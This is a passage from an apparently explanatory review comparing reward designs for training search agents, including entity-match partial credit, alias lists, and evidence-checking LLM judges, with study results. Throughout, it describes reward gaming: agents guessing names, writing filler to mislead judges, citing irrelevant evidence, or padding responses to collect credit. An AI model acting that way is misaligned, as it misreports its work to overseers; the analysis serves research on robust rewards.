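A developer could catch many of these entries with little compute by searching for each variant in the question and in thoughts about unrelated questions. A variant that often appears where it doesn't belong is too vague to use. Zhao and colleagues don't describe such a filter.

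Robust Matching also takes much less compute than a live judge. It makes one short request to a language model for each entity and reuses the results throughout training. The standard experiment ran for 80 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, which produced about 41,000 rollouts. A live judge would have to read the thoughts in all of them, including those with correct answers, because the highest match rate in a group affects the other rollouts' rewards.

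### Curated alias lists

Developers could also use existing lists of alternative names. In Wikidata, volunteers maintain a main label and a list of other names for each item in each language. The entry for Beijing includes "Peking", so exact matching against these lists would accept that name without also accepting "Australia" for "Austria".

Wikidata attaches each list of variants to a particular item, so using its lists avoids confusing the two Georgias. The lists can also include former and foreign names that a language model might not generate. However, different items can share an alias, so a match still doesn't prove which item the agent's answer refers to.

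Alias lists are also weak on coverage. Famous places often have many aliases, but obscure people and events may have none, and deep-research questions are deliberately built around obscure entities. Some entities that WebSailor's question-builder finds on the web may have no Wikidata entry. Alias lists would be easier to use with the Waypoint Coverage Reward, because all its waypoints come from Wikidata, but Wu and colleagues match only the official titles.

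A sensible combination would start with the curated aliases, use a language model to add missing ones, and then remove any that are too vague. Zhao and colleagues don't compare their variants with an alias list, so it's unclear how much the language model adds for entities that such a list already covers well.

### LLM judges that check evidence

An LLM judge is the loosest matcher because it can accept any wording it rates as equivalent, such as "RGS Founder's Medal", a translation or a description that never uses the name. This flexibility also lets an agent mislead it with relevant-sounding filler.

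Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, a method from *Chaining the Evidence*, tries to prevent this by making the judge check more than whether a name appears. Before training, a language model breaks each question into short factual statements and replaces the unknown entities with placeholders. For the polar question, the statements might be:

- E0 led a polar expedition aboard E1.
- E1 was named after an Austrian admiral, E2.
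- E0 proposed an international scientific initiative, E3.
- E0 received a high honour, E4, from a British geographical society, E5.

E0 is the answer. These statements, or rubrics, come from the question alone, so the method doesn't need a list of ground-truth entities.

After each rollout, the judge first searches the agent's final response for an explicit name for each placeholder. A statement fails if any of its placeholders has no name, and the judge must not guess a name that the agent only implied. Unlike E-GRPO's matcher, the judge ignores the agent's earlier thoughts, so a passing mention of a possible medal in those thoughts earns nothing.

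The judge then fills the names into each remaining statement and checks whether the agent's cited sources support it, using the search extracts and page text that the agent retrieved from those sources. The program accepts at most 20 cited addresses so that the agent can't game the check by citing a huge number of pages.

Finally, a program checks that the supported statements connect to the agent's answer. It links each statement to the entities in it, then follows the links from the answer and counts only the statements it reaches. Suppose an agent answers "Karl Weyprecht" but names a different ship that was also named after an Austrian admiral. Its sources may support the statement about the ship's name. But if they don't support the claim that Weyprecht led an expedition aboard that ship, nothing connects the ship to the answer, and the statement about its name earns no credit.

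The rubric score is the share of all statements that pass every check. The judge never compares the agent's names with recorded ones, which avoids the usual problem with paraphrase. "RGS Founder's Medal" counts as much as the full name if the sources support it. Filler is also less useful, because the agent can choose which pages to cite but doesn't write them.

The judge can accept a wrong entity if it fits the clues. Julius von Payer co-led the expedition aboard the *Tegetthoff*, and the failed agent found him in a list of the society's medallists. If the agent had cited those pages, the judge could have accepted several statements about him, although it should have rejected the claim that he proposed the International Polar Year.

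The method limits this danger by giving the rubric reward only when the final answer is correct. A correct answer gets 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for its rubric score relative to the best in the group, and a wrong answer gets 0. The reward therefore separates thorough correct answers from lucky ones, but near-misses get no partial credit. Giving them that credit is the main purpose of E-GRPO.

One training question shows the difference. It begins with a charity that supports three health organisations, leads through a city known for its stone buildings and asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. An agent trained only on final answers worked from the last few clues. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul as the city, never settled the matter and still gave the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. An agent trained with the rubrics identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, named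 the charity and the hospital, and cited sources for the whole chain. An outcome reward gives both agents 1, but the rubric reward is higher for the second.

### How reliable is the judge?

*Chaining the Evidence* reports a manual check of the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. The judge's decisions were correct for 97.7% of 128 hidden entities and 95.1% of 164 statements, or three mistakes on entities and eight on statements.

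All these decisions came from only 10 rollouts. One confusing response can cause several mistakes, so decisions within a rollout aren't independent, and the results are less certain than the totals suggest. The agent that produced the rollouts hadn't yet had any reinforcement learning, so the check doesn't show how accurate the judge would be once an agent had trained against it.

An experiment with the 4-billion-parameter agent gives better evidence that the extra checks matter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training with the full method and with one check removed:

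| Test | Full method | No entity check | No chain check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 17.5 | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.7 | 23.2 | 20.8 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 54.0 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| GAIA | 50.2 | 46.6 | 44.0 |

Removing the chain check lowered the average by 4.7 points, about twice as much as removing the entity check. Without the chain check, the agent learned to find entities that fitted individual statements but had nothing to do with its answer. An LLM judge can therefore reward irrelevant work even when it requires names and sources. Chance could explain part of the difference on any single test, but all four scores fell by much more than the gaps between Robust Matching and exact matching.

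These checks take a lot of compute. Training used 2,234 questions, eight rollouts per question and three passes through the data, or about 54,000 rollouts. If each rollout needed one request to find the names and another to check the sources, the judge would handle about 107,000 requests in addition to marking the final answers. Many of them would include long extracts from web pages.

### The matchers side by side

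| Matcher | Misses it repairs | Main false credit | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | None | Guesses, copied names, short names inside longer ones | Negligible |
| Normalisation | Capitals, apostrophes, most accents | Short abbreviations that become ordinary words | Negligible |
| Edit distance | Typing errors, small spelling differences | Similar names, dates and numbers | Low |
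| Word overlap | Word order, some missing words | Common words and words from the question | Negligible |
| Robust Matching | Abbreviations, synonyms and paraphrases on the list | Short or vague variants | One model request per entity, before training |
| Curated aliases | Former, foreign and alternative names | Aliases that several things share | Negligible after a database lookup |
| LLM judge | Almost any wording | Filler that the agent learns to write | At least one model request per rollout |
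| LLM judge with evidence checks | Almost any wording | Wrong entities that fit the clues, judging errors | At least two model requests per rollout, with web text to read |

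## How closely does the match rate track correct answers?

Rollouts that name more ground-truth entities are more often correct, but the link is moderate at best. In one study, correct rollouts named more entities than failed ones on about four questions in five. In another, the number of names in a rollout only weakly predicted whether its answer was right. Neither study shows that making an agent name more entities improves its accuracy.

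### Correct and failed rollouts on the same question

Zhao and colleagues measured the link between entity matches and correct answers in WebSailor-7B, an existing search agent trained without a reward for naming entities. They ran it eight times on each question in a sample from SailorFog-QA. They counted the entities named in each run by exact matching, then compared the average for correct runs with the average for failed runs on the same question.

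Of the 2,426 questions where the average match rates differed, correct rollouts had the higher average on 1,939 (about 80%) and failed rollouts on 487. If the match rate were unrelated to correctness, correct rollouts would have been ahead on only about half, so the two are related.

The comparison works only for questions that the agent answered correctly in some attempts but not others. If it gets a question right half the time, eight attempts will almost always include both outcomes, but if it gets a question right one time in twenty, they usually won't. The comparison therefore under-represents the hardest questions, where partial credit matters most because all eight attempts often fail.

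The 80% also doesn't mean that the match rate correctly sorts 80% of individual rollouts. Suppose that on one question, three correct rollouts name four, two and two entities, and five failed ones name three, three, three, two and two. The correct rollouts have the higher average, 2.67 against 2.6, so the question counts toward the 80%. But if each correct rollout is paired with each failed one, the failed rollout names more entities in six of the 15 pairs, the correct one names more in five, and four are ties.

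Averaging makes a modest difference between rollouts look more dependable than it is. Suppose match rates were normally distributed and four of the eight rollouts were correct. If the correct rollouts had the higher average match rate 80% of the time, a randomly chosen correct rollout would have a higher match rate than a randomly chosen failed one only about 66% of the time.

E-GRPO uses the match rate only to rank wrong answers against each other, but this comparison of 1,939 questions is between right and wrong answers. A failed rollout with three matching names may well be closer to the answer than one with none, but the comparison doesn't test that. A direct test could restart failed rollouts partway through and count how often they then succeed.

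### How the match rates are spread

Zhao and colleagues also plotted the normalised match rates of individual rollouts. Correct rollouts cluster sharply at 1, the maximum. Many failed rollouts are at 0, and the rest, which Zhao and colleagues regard as near-misses, are spread across the middle and upper part of the scale.

Some of this pattern comes from the way the rate is calculated. In every group where any rollout names an entity, at least one rollout must score 1. If the agent answers an easy question correctly all eight times, that top score belongs to a correct rollout. If it fails a very hard question all eight times without naming any entity, all eight failures score 0. The plot covers all the rollouts, apparently including these groups, so part of the separation may only reflect differences in question difficulty. The question-by-question comparison doesn't have this problem.

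A high match rate in a failed rollout is also ambiguous. The agent may have found nearly every entity and made a mistake at the end, or it may have named just one entity when the others named none. Some of the names may be guesses, like the Founder's Medal in the failed polar rollout. Robust Matching changes the distributions but doesn't resolve these ambiguities.

### Names in thoughts and names in search results

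The match rate separates correct rollouts from failed ones less clearly if the program also searches the text that tools return. Zhao and colleagues found that many more failed rollouts had high match rates when they counted names anywhere in the rollout. They read some of these rollouts and found that a search extract often contained a key entity that the agent never used in its reasoning.

An agent can easily get credit for an entity that only appears in its search results. The failed polar agent sent three queries in its first call, which could return up to 30 titles and extracts before it had worked anything out. One of the results named the *Tegetthoff*. If the agent had ignored that result and pursued a different expedition, matching against the whole rollout would still have credited it with finding the ship.

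Correct rollouts gain few matches from the extra text if their thoughts already contain most of the names. Failed rollouts have more names left to match, so the gap between the two groups narrows and the match rate becomes less useful for distinguishing them.

Retrieved text can still be a useful guide if the matcher checks for evidence instead of names. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) divided each training question into smaller questions and recorded which passages support the answer to each. Their measure, evidence coverage, is the share of these smaller questions for which the agent retrieved every required passage, so an unrelated page that contains the right name does not raise the score.

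One study tested two versions of a 4-billion-parameter agent on 1,200 questions, one trained only on final answers and the other also trained on evidence coverage. Both versions gave better answers on questions where their coverage was higher. This supports the idea that finding the intermediate facts is associated with answering correctly, but evidence coverage is a stricter measure than checking whether a name appears in the agent's thoughts.

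### A weaker link in self-play

Wu and colleagues, who devised the Waypoint Coverage Reward, measured the Spearman correlation between waypoint coverage and correctness throughout training. This statistic ranks the rollouts by coverage and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that high-coverage rollouts are no more likely to be correct than low-coverage ones. The correlation began near zero or slightly negative and rose to 0.16.

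A correlation of 0.16 is weak. Suppose half of all rollouts are correct, and you divide them into equal groups with high and low coverage. A correlation of 0.16 between group and correctness would mean that 58% of the high-coverage rollouts are correct, compared with 42% of the low-coverage ones. If you used coverage to predict which rollouts are correct, you would be wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% if you guessed at random. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 2.6%.

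Wu and colleagues also report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. This is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this large if there were no link. It is strong evidence that the correlation isn't zero, but it doesn't show that the correlation is large, because with enough data even a very weak link gives a tiny p-value.

A correlation of 0.16 has a p-value that small with about 1,600 independent rollouts, and the agent produced up to 1,280 rollouts in a single training step. With 100 rollouts, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.11, which most researchers would treat as inconclusive. Rollouts on the same question aren't independent, so the true p-value is probably larger.

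Wu and colleagues call the effect modest and describe coverage as an approximate signal rather than a precise check on the agent's work. They argue that a modest signal can still help because GRPO needs only relative differences between rollouts on the same question. In the later part of training, accuracy generally rose as coverage rose.

### Why the two results differ

The 80% and 0.16 figures are closer than they look, because the first compares averages and the second describes single rollouts. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a correlation of 0.16 within groups of eight would give correct rollouts the higher average match rate on about 68% of questions. Reaching 80% of questions would take a correlation of about 0.29. Zhao and colleagues' link is still stronger, but both links are modest for single rollouts.

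The agents also differed in how well they could search at the start. WebSailor-7B could already search, and its developers had built SailorFog-QA to train it. Wu and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that averaged only 1.4 search turns per question at first and 5.1 by the end. Early on, it had few chances to find waypoints, and many of its correct answers probably came from memory, which would explain why the correlation began near zero.

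The questions also changed during training. The Proposer received a higher reward for questions that the Solver failed, so its questions became harder. Wu and colleagues also sorted the training data so that questions built from larger graphs came first. The rise to 0.16 could reflect a better agent, a different mix of questions or both. They don't say whether they calculated the correlation within each question or across all questions. A correlation across all questions would also reflect differences in difficulty.

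The lists of names differ too. A waypoint list always includes the start of the path, which a solver may not need, as with Annis Field Dunbar in the archive question. It also uses official Wikidata titles, which an agent may shorten. Both differences add errors unrelated to research quality, which weaken the correlation.

Including the answer on the list would instead make the match rate appear to track correctness more closely. Suppose two rollouts each find two of three intermediate entities, but only one gives the right answer. If the list leaves out the answer, their match rates are equal. If the list includes it, the correct rollout will probably match three of the four names and the incorrect one only two. That difference comes entirely from counting the answer itself.

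Wu and colleagues exclude the answer from their entity lists, so it doesn't inflate their correlation. Zhao and colleagues have no such rule, though the polar list omits the answer. If their other lists include it, it accounts for part of the lead on the 1,939 questions.

*PrimeSeeker* (2026) rewards a search agent for covering recorded steps towards an answer. Intermediate steps earn partial credit even if the final answer is wrong, but steps that confirm the answer count only in a correct rollout. A search query, a related topic or an unsupported claim doesn't cover a step.

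Rollout length could strengthen or weaken the correlation, because a longer rollout has more thoughts in which a name can appear. The correlation will be stronger if an agent tends to fail by giving up early, since its failures will contain fewer names, but may be weaker if it tends to fail after a long and confused search. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may partly reflect how long or how intensively the agent searched. Comparing rollouts of equal length would help show how much length affects the correlation, but neither study reports such a comparison.

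### Comparing agents instead of rollouts

Correlations are much stronger when each data point is a whole agent. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) tested four agents on 200 BrowseComp questions. A language model judged whether each agent had gathered enough evidence to answer. The share of questions with enough evidence had a 0.99 correlation with the share answered correctly, whereas the number of tool calls had only a 0.12 correlation with accuracy.

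With only four agents, adding a fifth could change either figure a great deal. Some contrast with 0.16 is also to be expected, because averaging over 200 questions removes most of the luck in individual rollouts and leaves mainly the difference between strong and weak agents. GRPO needs a measure that can rank eight attempts by the same agent, and a measure can do that poorly even if it ranks different agents almost perfectly.

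Agents that find similar shares of the needed facts can differ widely in accuracy. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) used 1,608 questions set in an imagined future, each with a list of the facts needed to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 6.0% of the facts and answered 7.6% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro found 6.4% and answered 18.4% correctly.

### Prediction, rising together and cause

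Three claims about the match rate are easily confused: that it predicts which of a given agent's rollouts are correct, that it rises with accuracy during training, and that raising it causes accuracy to rise. A developer who rewards matching names is relying on the third.

The comparison of 1,939 and 487 questions and the correlation of 0.16 support only the claim that the names predict success. Some rollouts may begin with a good search that leads to both the names and the answer. The names would then predict success even if writing them down contributed nothing to it.

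Zhao and colleagues tracked their 30-billion-parameter agents over 80 training steps and found that the match rate and accuracy rose together under both E-GRPO and ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO doesn't reward entity matches, so in that run the match rate must have risen as a by-product of learning to answer questions. Many other features of a good rollout probably rose too, and rewarding them wouldn't necessarily help.

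The match rate and accuracy were both higher under E-GRPO than under GRPO. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the advantage in matching "directly translates" into better answers. The two runs differed only in the reward, so the higher accuracy is evidence that the reward helped, though results usually vary somewhat between runs. It doesn't show that matching more names caused the improvement, because E-GRPO also gives the agent something to learn from when every answer is wrong and changes how strongly training discourages each failure.

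The E-GRPO agent had a higher match rate than the GRPO agent but made fewer tool calls, so more searching doesn't explain the difference. Longer thoughts might, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how long the thoughts were.

Increasing the bonus for naming entities didn't improve the answers either. When the researchers raised alpha from 0.3 to 0.5 with the 7-billion-parameter agent, its scores fell on all four research tests, and on two of them it did worse than with no partial credit at all. They suggest that too large a bonus distracts the agent from the final answer. They don't report the match rate in that run, so it's unclear whether the agent named more entities while answering fewer questions correctly.

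An experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to testing the cause. Their reward gives credit to the search that found new evidence. In a second version, they shuffled the credit among rollouts at the same search step on the same question. This kept the total credit the same but often gave it to the wrong search. Average answer scores on seven tests were 51.25 without evidence credit, 52.22 with shuffled credit and 54.34 with correctly placed credit.

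About a third of the gain remained when the credit was shuffled, so most of it depended on rewarding the searches that found something. Nobody appears to have tried the same test with E-GRPO. If shuffling the match rates among rollouts with wrong answers removed its advantage over GRPO, that would be good evidence that the names themselves matter.

*Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* changed coverage directly by giving models every fact on the list. Qwen3-32B answered 18.4% of the questions correctly when it had to search for the facts and 91.0% when it was given them. Having the evidence therefore improves answers, although models given every fact still got between 9% and 33% of the questions wrong. But a higher match rate doesn't always mean that an agent has the evidence, because it can raise the rate just by guessing a name.

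### Why training can weaken the link

Before training, an agent has no reason to mention a name unless it helps answer the question. Once training rewards the agent for mentioning names, it has a reason to include them even when they don't help, so the match rate may no longer correlate with correct answers.

For example, suppose an agent names a certain entity in 45 of 100 rollouts, having found it in 40 and guessed it in five. A mention is then good evidence that the agent found the entity, because 89% of mentions reflect a real finding. If training teaches the agent to guess the name whenever it hasn't found the entity, all 100 rollouts will contain the name, but the agent will still have found the entity in only 40. The match rate for that entity will have risen from 45% to 100% with no improvement in the agent's research, and the name will no longer distinguish rollouts where the agent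 found the entity from those where it guessed.

Prompting agents to maximise a reward can also make their work worse, even without any training. *GRACE-DS* (2026) prompted data-science agents to maximise a reward for the quality of their intermediate steps. The reward rose slightly at most, and the quality of their work on hidden tests fell.

The available evidence doesn't show this happening with entity matches. The correlation Wu and colleagues measured rose while the agent was earning credit for waypoints. However, it started near zero, when the agent barely searched, and the run lasted only 195 steps. The correlation may have risen because the agent was learning to search, which could hide a smaller decline caused by gaming. Zhao and colleagues report the question-by-question comparison only for WebSailor-7B, so it's unknown whether correct rollouts would still have higher match rates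 on 80% of questions after training with E-GRPO.

An agent trained with the extra reward might learn to collect credit without doing the research. If so, its answers would be worse than those of an agent trained without the reward at the same level of coverage. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for evidence coverage, which averaged 27.5% for the agent trained only on final answers and 32.0% for the one also trained on coverage. At the same coverage, the two agents' answers were of broadly similar quality, and those of the agent trained on coverage weren't consistently better. The extra evidence therefore seems to have been about as useful as the rest, although the questions at each level weren't the same for both agents.

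## Does training on entity matches produce better agents?

In the original experiments, agents trained on entity matches usually answered more questions correctly than those trained with ordinary GRPO. The gain was clearest for a small model. For a larger one, it was less than 1.5 points on each research test. An independent comparison found gains on two research tests and mostly losses on two others. Researchers also disagree about whether a wrong answer should earn any credit.

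### The original experiments

Zhao and colleagues started with two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and trained both to imitate about 11,000 worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning on about 1,000 questions, training one agent with GRPO and another with E-GRPO in each set-up.

The 7B model trained in two environments, one where its tools searched a local 2024 copy of Wikipedia and one where they searched the live web. The 30B model trained only with live web search. The 11 tests consisted of seven sets of factual questions, some needing several steps, and four harder tests of web research.

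On the seven factual tests, the locally trained 7B agent averaged 64.2% with E-GRPO and 61.4% with GRPO, up from 60.2% before reinforcement learning. E-GRPO was ahead on six tests and slightly behind on PopQA, at 50.2% against 50.4%. The agents had searched only a fixed copy of Wikipedia in training, but what they learned carried over to live web search, where they averaged 67.8% with E-GRPO and 66.2% with GRPO.

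The agents trained on the web took the four research tests, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Test | 7B, GRPO | 7B, E-GRPO | 30B, GRPO | 30B, E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 33.0 | 36.9 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| BrowseComp | 6.3 | 9.3 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 17.5 | 18.1 | 25.7 | 26.4 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.7 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

These scores compare training methods on small models and don't show what current systems can do. Zhao and colleagues used little data because they wanted to test the method rather than build the strongest agent.

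The 30B gains are small enough to be due to chance. On GAIA, the gain is three more correct answers in 309 attempts. On BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions, it is about 23 more in roughly 3,800 attempts. The 7B agent's gain on BrowseComp is harder to attribute to chance, because it gave about 114 more correct answers than the GRPO agent, an increase of nearly 50%.

Across both environments, E-GRPO scored higher in 19 of 22 comparisons, tied one and lost two. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because all 22 come from only three pairs of trained agents. If one training run happened to go well, it would raise that agent's score on every test.

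### Three attempts at each question

E-GRPO's gains over GRPO were larger when the agents had three attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer. On GAIA, the 7B agent scored 44.7% both before reinforcement learning and after GRPO, but 51.5% after E-GRPO. Across the four research tests, the 7B agent's average gain was 3.7 points with three attempts and 2.2 points with one. The 30B agent's was 2.1 points with three attempts and 0.9 with one.

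Zhao and colleagues argue that GRPO mostly refines strategies that already work, whereas E-GRPO also encourages promising but unfinished lines of search. They reason that this gives the agent a wider range of approaches, so at least one of three attempts is more likely to succeed.

Some of the difference is arithmetic. If an agent succeeds on 10% of independent attempts, it has a 27.1% chance of at least one success in three. Raising its success rate to 11% raises that chance to 29.5%, so a gain of 1 point becomes a gain of 2.4 even if the attempts are no more varied. The 30B agent's lead on GAIA is also only three questions, since it solved 67 of the 103 at least once and the GRPO agent solved 64.

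### Mistakes that remained

Zhao and colleagues read failed rollouts and found two kinds of mistake that they don't expect E-GRPO to fix. In one, the agent loses track of the question. For example, an agent was asked for the year in which a performer first played a multi-screen instrument. It began with a sensible search that mentioned the early 1970s, but then shifted to the Museum of Modern Art, stopped searching for a date and eventually ran out of context.

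In the other failure, the agent sends several similar queries at once and misses the useful result among all the text they return. One agent sent three queries about an appointment to a central bank's board, and only the third included the important word "Chair". Suggested remedies are to remind the agent of the original question from time to time and to penalise redundant queries.

### How much partial credit works best?

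The 7B agent's scores on all four research tests rose as Zhao and colleagues increased alpha, the weight of the partial credit, from 0 (ordinary GRPO), and peaked at 0.3. Performance fell at 0.5. They compared these values on the same tests they used for the main results, so if they chose 0.3 because of these scores, the 7B agent's lead over GRPO is probably slightly exaggerated.

They also trained the 30B agent with an alpha that fell steadily from 0.3 to 0 over the first 60 of 80 steps. It scored 48.2% on GAIA, 12.8% on BrowseComp, 26.2% on BrowseComp-ZH and 47.3% on xbench-DeepSearch, almost the same as with a constant alpha.

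Alpha cancels when every answer in a group is wrong, so lowering it didn't change the advantages in those groups until it reached 0. The agent then trained for 20 steps with ordinary GRPO. The result suggests that partial credit added little in those last steps, but it provides almost no evidence about a gentler reward for groups in which every answer fails.

Wu and colleagues, who devised the Waypoint Coverage Reward, continued training an existing search agent, Search-R1-7B, with alpha at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and found that the choice hardly mattered. The average scores on seven tests were within 0.3 points of each other, and 0.3 was again the best alpha. The comparison didn't include an alpha of 0, so it doesn't show how much the partial credit helped that agent.

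### An independent comparison

In January 2026, a team from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI compared GRPO and E-GRPO with its own rubric method in *Chaining the Evidence*. The team trained agents with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters using a context limit of 64,000 tokens, then tested them with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

At 30 billion parameters and 64,000 tokens, E-GRPO scored 13.1% on BrowseComp, below GRPO's 16.0%. On BrowseComp-ZH it scored 17.1%, far below GRPO's 24.1%. It was slightly ahead on GAIA, at 52.8% against 51.1%. The next table shows E-GRPO's lead over GRPO in percentage points, with a minus sign where it was behind:

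| Agent | Context in testing | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 64,000 | −1.4 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +1.9 |
| 4B | 128,000 | −0.2 | +2.7 | +3.7 | +1.3 |
| 30B | 64,000 | −2.9 | −7.0 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| 30B | 128,000 | −0.4 | −2.1 | +3.7 | +4.2 |

E-GRPO scored lower than GRPO on BrowseComp in all four rows and higher on xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA in all four. Its average over the four tests was higher than GRPO's in every row except the third. Each agent appears twice, so the rows aren't four independent results. Most of the gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the 7-point loss on BrowseComp-ZH probably isn't.

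Doubling the 30B agents' context removed most of that loss. It raised the E-GRPO agent's score on BrowseComp-ZH by 6.9 points and the GRPO agent's by only 2.0. The E-GRPO agent may therefore have run out of context more often at the shorter limit, perhaps because it wrote longer thoughts or searched more. We can't check this from the team's training curves, which cover GRPO and the rubric method but not E-GRPO.

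The team also tested the agents on DeepResearch Bench, which has agents write reports on PhD-level tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each report for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it followed instructions. With 4 billion parameters, the agent trained with E-GRPO scored 36.59 and the one trained with GRPO scored 34.79. With 30 billion, the E-GRPO agent scored 36.12 and the GRPO agent 39.30, and the E-GRPO agent scored lower on all four criteria.

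That second result is odd because the 30B agent scored lower than the 4B agent trained by the same method, and lower than the 37.51 it had scored before reinforcement learning. Something evidently went wrong in that training run, but without a repeat it's impossible to tell whether E-GRPO caused it.

### How the two set-ups differed

*Chaining the Evidence* describes the E-GRPO reward as the share of the correct hidden entities that the agent identifies in its reasoning. It doesn't specify whether the program looked for exact strings, whether it searched only the agent's thoughts, or where the entity lists came from. It gives the weight of the rubric reward, 0.3, but not that of E-GRPO's partial credit. Any of these choices could change the result, so the comparison may not have tested quite the same reward as the original E-GRPO.

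The rest of the training also differed from the original web experiments:

| | Zhao and colleagues | *Chaining the Evidence* |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
| Larger model | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
| Imitation training | About 11,000 examples | 832 examples |
| Questions for reinforcement learning | About 1,000, from the SailorFog-QA method | 2,234, from DeepDive |
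| Passes through the questions | About 5 | 3 |
| Context in training | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| Reading a web page | A second model extracts what is relevant | The agent reads the first 10,000 characters and can search for a keyword |

The choice of model could matter a great deal. The "Thinking" versions of Qwen reason at length before they act, which leaves room for more guesses. If the program searched that reasoning for names, these agents could have earned more false credit than the "Instruct" models did, but nobody has checked this.

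Each team also compared its own method with a rival's. Developers tend to spend more effort getting their own method to work, which may have favoured E-GRPO in the first study and the rubric method in the second.

### What the Waypoint Coverage Reward added

Wu and colleagues made two changes to an existing form of self-play. The Proposer wrote its questions from a path through Wikidata instead of an isolated answer, and the Solver earned partial credit for naming the entities on that path. To separate the effects of these changes, Wu and colleagues added them one at a time when training Qwen3-8B.

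Ordinary self-play averaged 54.9% on seven tests. Path-based questions raised the average to 55.2%, and adding the Waypoint Coverage Reward raised it to 56.1%. The reward's gain of 0.9 points is small but probably real, since the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.1 or 0.2 points. The full method's average gain over ordinary self-play was 0.6 to 9.9 points, depending on the model, but this includes the effect of better questions. The 0.9-point gain is therefore a better estimate of what the partial credit contributed.

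About half of the 0.9 points came from one test, Bamboogle, where the score rose from 62.0% to 65.2%. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so this means about four more correct answers.

In the main experiment, training began with questions built from the largest graphs. In a second version without that ordering, the reward raised the average score by a similar amount, from 55.0% to 55.8%, which makes the average gain more convincing. But this time the score on Bamboogle fell by 1.6 points, and most of the gain came from two other tests of multi-step questions. The reward seems to help with such questions in general, but the scores on individual tests are too noisy to show which ones.

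### Does the reward make agents search more or less?

Zhao and colleagues found that E-GRPO agents made fewer tool calls than GRPO agents throughout training, including in a longer run of 120 steps. They argue that giving the agent credit for important entities makes its searches more direct and informative.

Wu and colleagues saw the opposite. Their agent began with an average of 1.4 searches per question. Ordinary self-play raised this to 3.5 and their full method to 5.1. They attribute the increase to the Solver looking for more evidence, but the full method also uses new questions, which may account for some of the extra searching over ordinary self-play.

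The different starting points probably explain much of the conflict. The agent that began with 1.4 searches needed to learn to search more. The E-GRPO agents had already imitated long rollouts and could make up to 40 tool calls, so they had more to gain from cutting waste.

E-GRPO also gives agents a reason to stop early. An agent that runs out of budget gets a reward of 0, while one that stops and gives a wrong answer can get up to 0.3. If five of eight rollouts run out of budget and the other three give wrong answers after finding the same number of entities, each of those three gets an advantage of +1.29. GRPO would give all eight an advantage of 0. E-GRPO training would therefore encourage the agent to finish in time, even with a wrong answer. This could reduce tool calls without improving the searches, although accuracy rose at the same time in the original study.

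Fewer searches can be a bad sign. *Chaining the Evidence* reports that tool calls also fell during GRPO training, and the team attributes this to shortcuts, such as guessing from the last few clues in a question. With the rubric reward, tool calls fell at first and then kept rising as the agent gathered more evidence. On BrowseComp questions that all the agents could finish, the rubric-trained agent cited an average of 4.3 pages, compared with 3.5 for the GRPO agent.

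Wu and colleagues also measured how much of the agent's thinking overlapped with the text it had retrieved. The share was 39.2% before training, 43.9% after ordinary self-play and 46.1% with their method. They take this as a sign that the agent made better use of its evidence, but an agent that just copied more names from its search results would show the same increase.

### Should wrong answers earn credit?

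E-GRPO and the Waypoint Coverage Reward give partial credit only to wrong answers, with the aim of learning from near-misses. A correct answer always gets a reward of 1, so an agent isn't penalized for reaching it by a route the question-builder didn't foresee.

The rubric method does the reverse, and so do two 2026 papers that reward a model for following a path through a knowledge graph. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, trained Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions built from a textbook. A wrong answer loses 1, and a correct answer earns 1 plus up to 0.8 if the model's reasoning mentions the concepts on the path. They withhold this bonus from wrong answers so that a model can't earn credit for mentioning the right concepts when its conclusion is wrong.

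They also subtract up to 1 for very long responses. They think rewarding only correct answers isn't enough to prevent padding, because models trained this way commonly write longer and longer responses, which are more likely to include the right words by chance.

Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, use the same rule for questions about diabetes and gastroparesis, a stomach disorder. They credit Stephen and Jha with showing that the rule makes training more stable. But Stephen and Jha compare the model before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning with the rule. None of these models trained with a path bonus for wrong answers, so the results don't isolate the rule's effect. The whole reinforcement-learning stage raised average accuracy from 87.3% to 89.5%.

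Rewarding only correct answers suits these questions because the models already get most of them right. Stephen and Jha estimate that even the untrained model would get only 15% to 20% of the two-step training questions wrong. At 20%, the chance that four independent attempts all fail is about 0.2%, so almost every group of four contains a correct answer that can receive the bonus. On deep-research questions, all the attempts in a group often fail, and the agent learns nothing from such a group if only correct answers are rewarded.

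Each approach can also push training the wrong way. E-GRPO encourages the best answer in a group even when all of them are wrong, and scoring correct answers on rubrics discourages the least thorough answer in a group where all are right. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, but seven meet every rubric and one meets half. The seven get a reward of 1 and the eighth gets 0.85, which gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65.

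### What happened when every rollout could earn rubric credit

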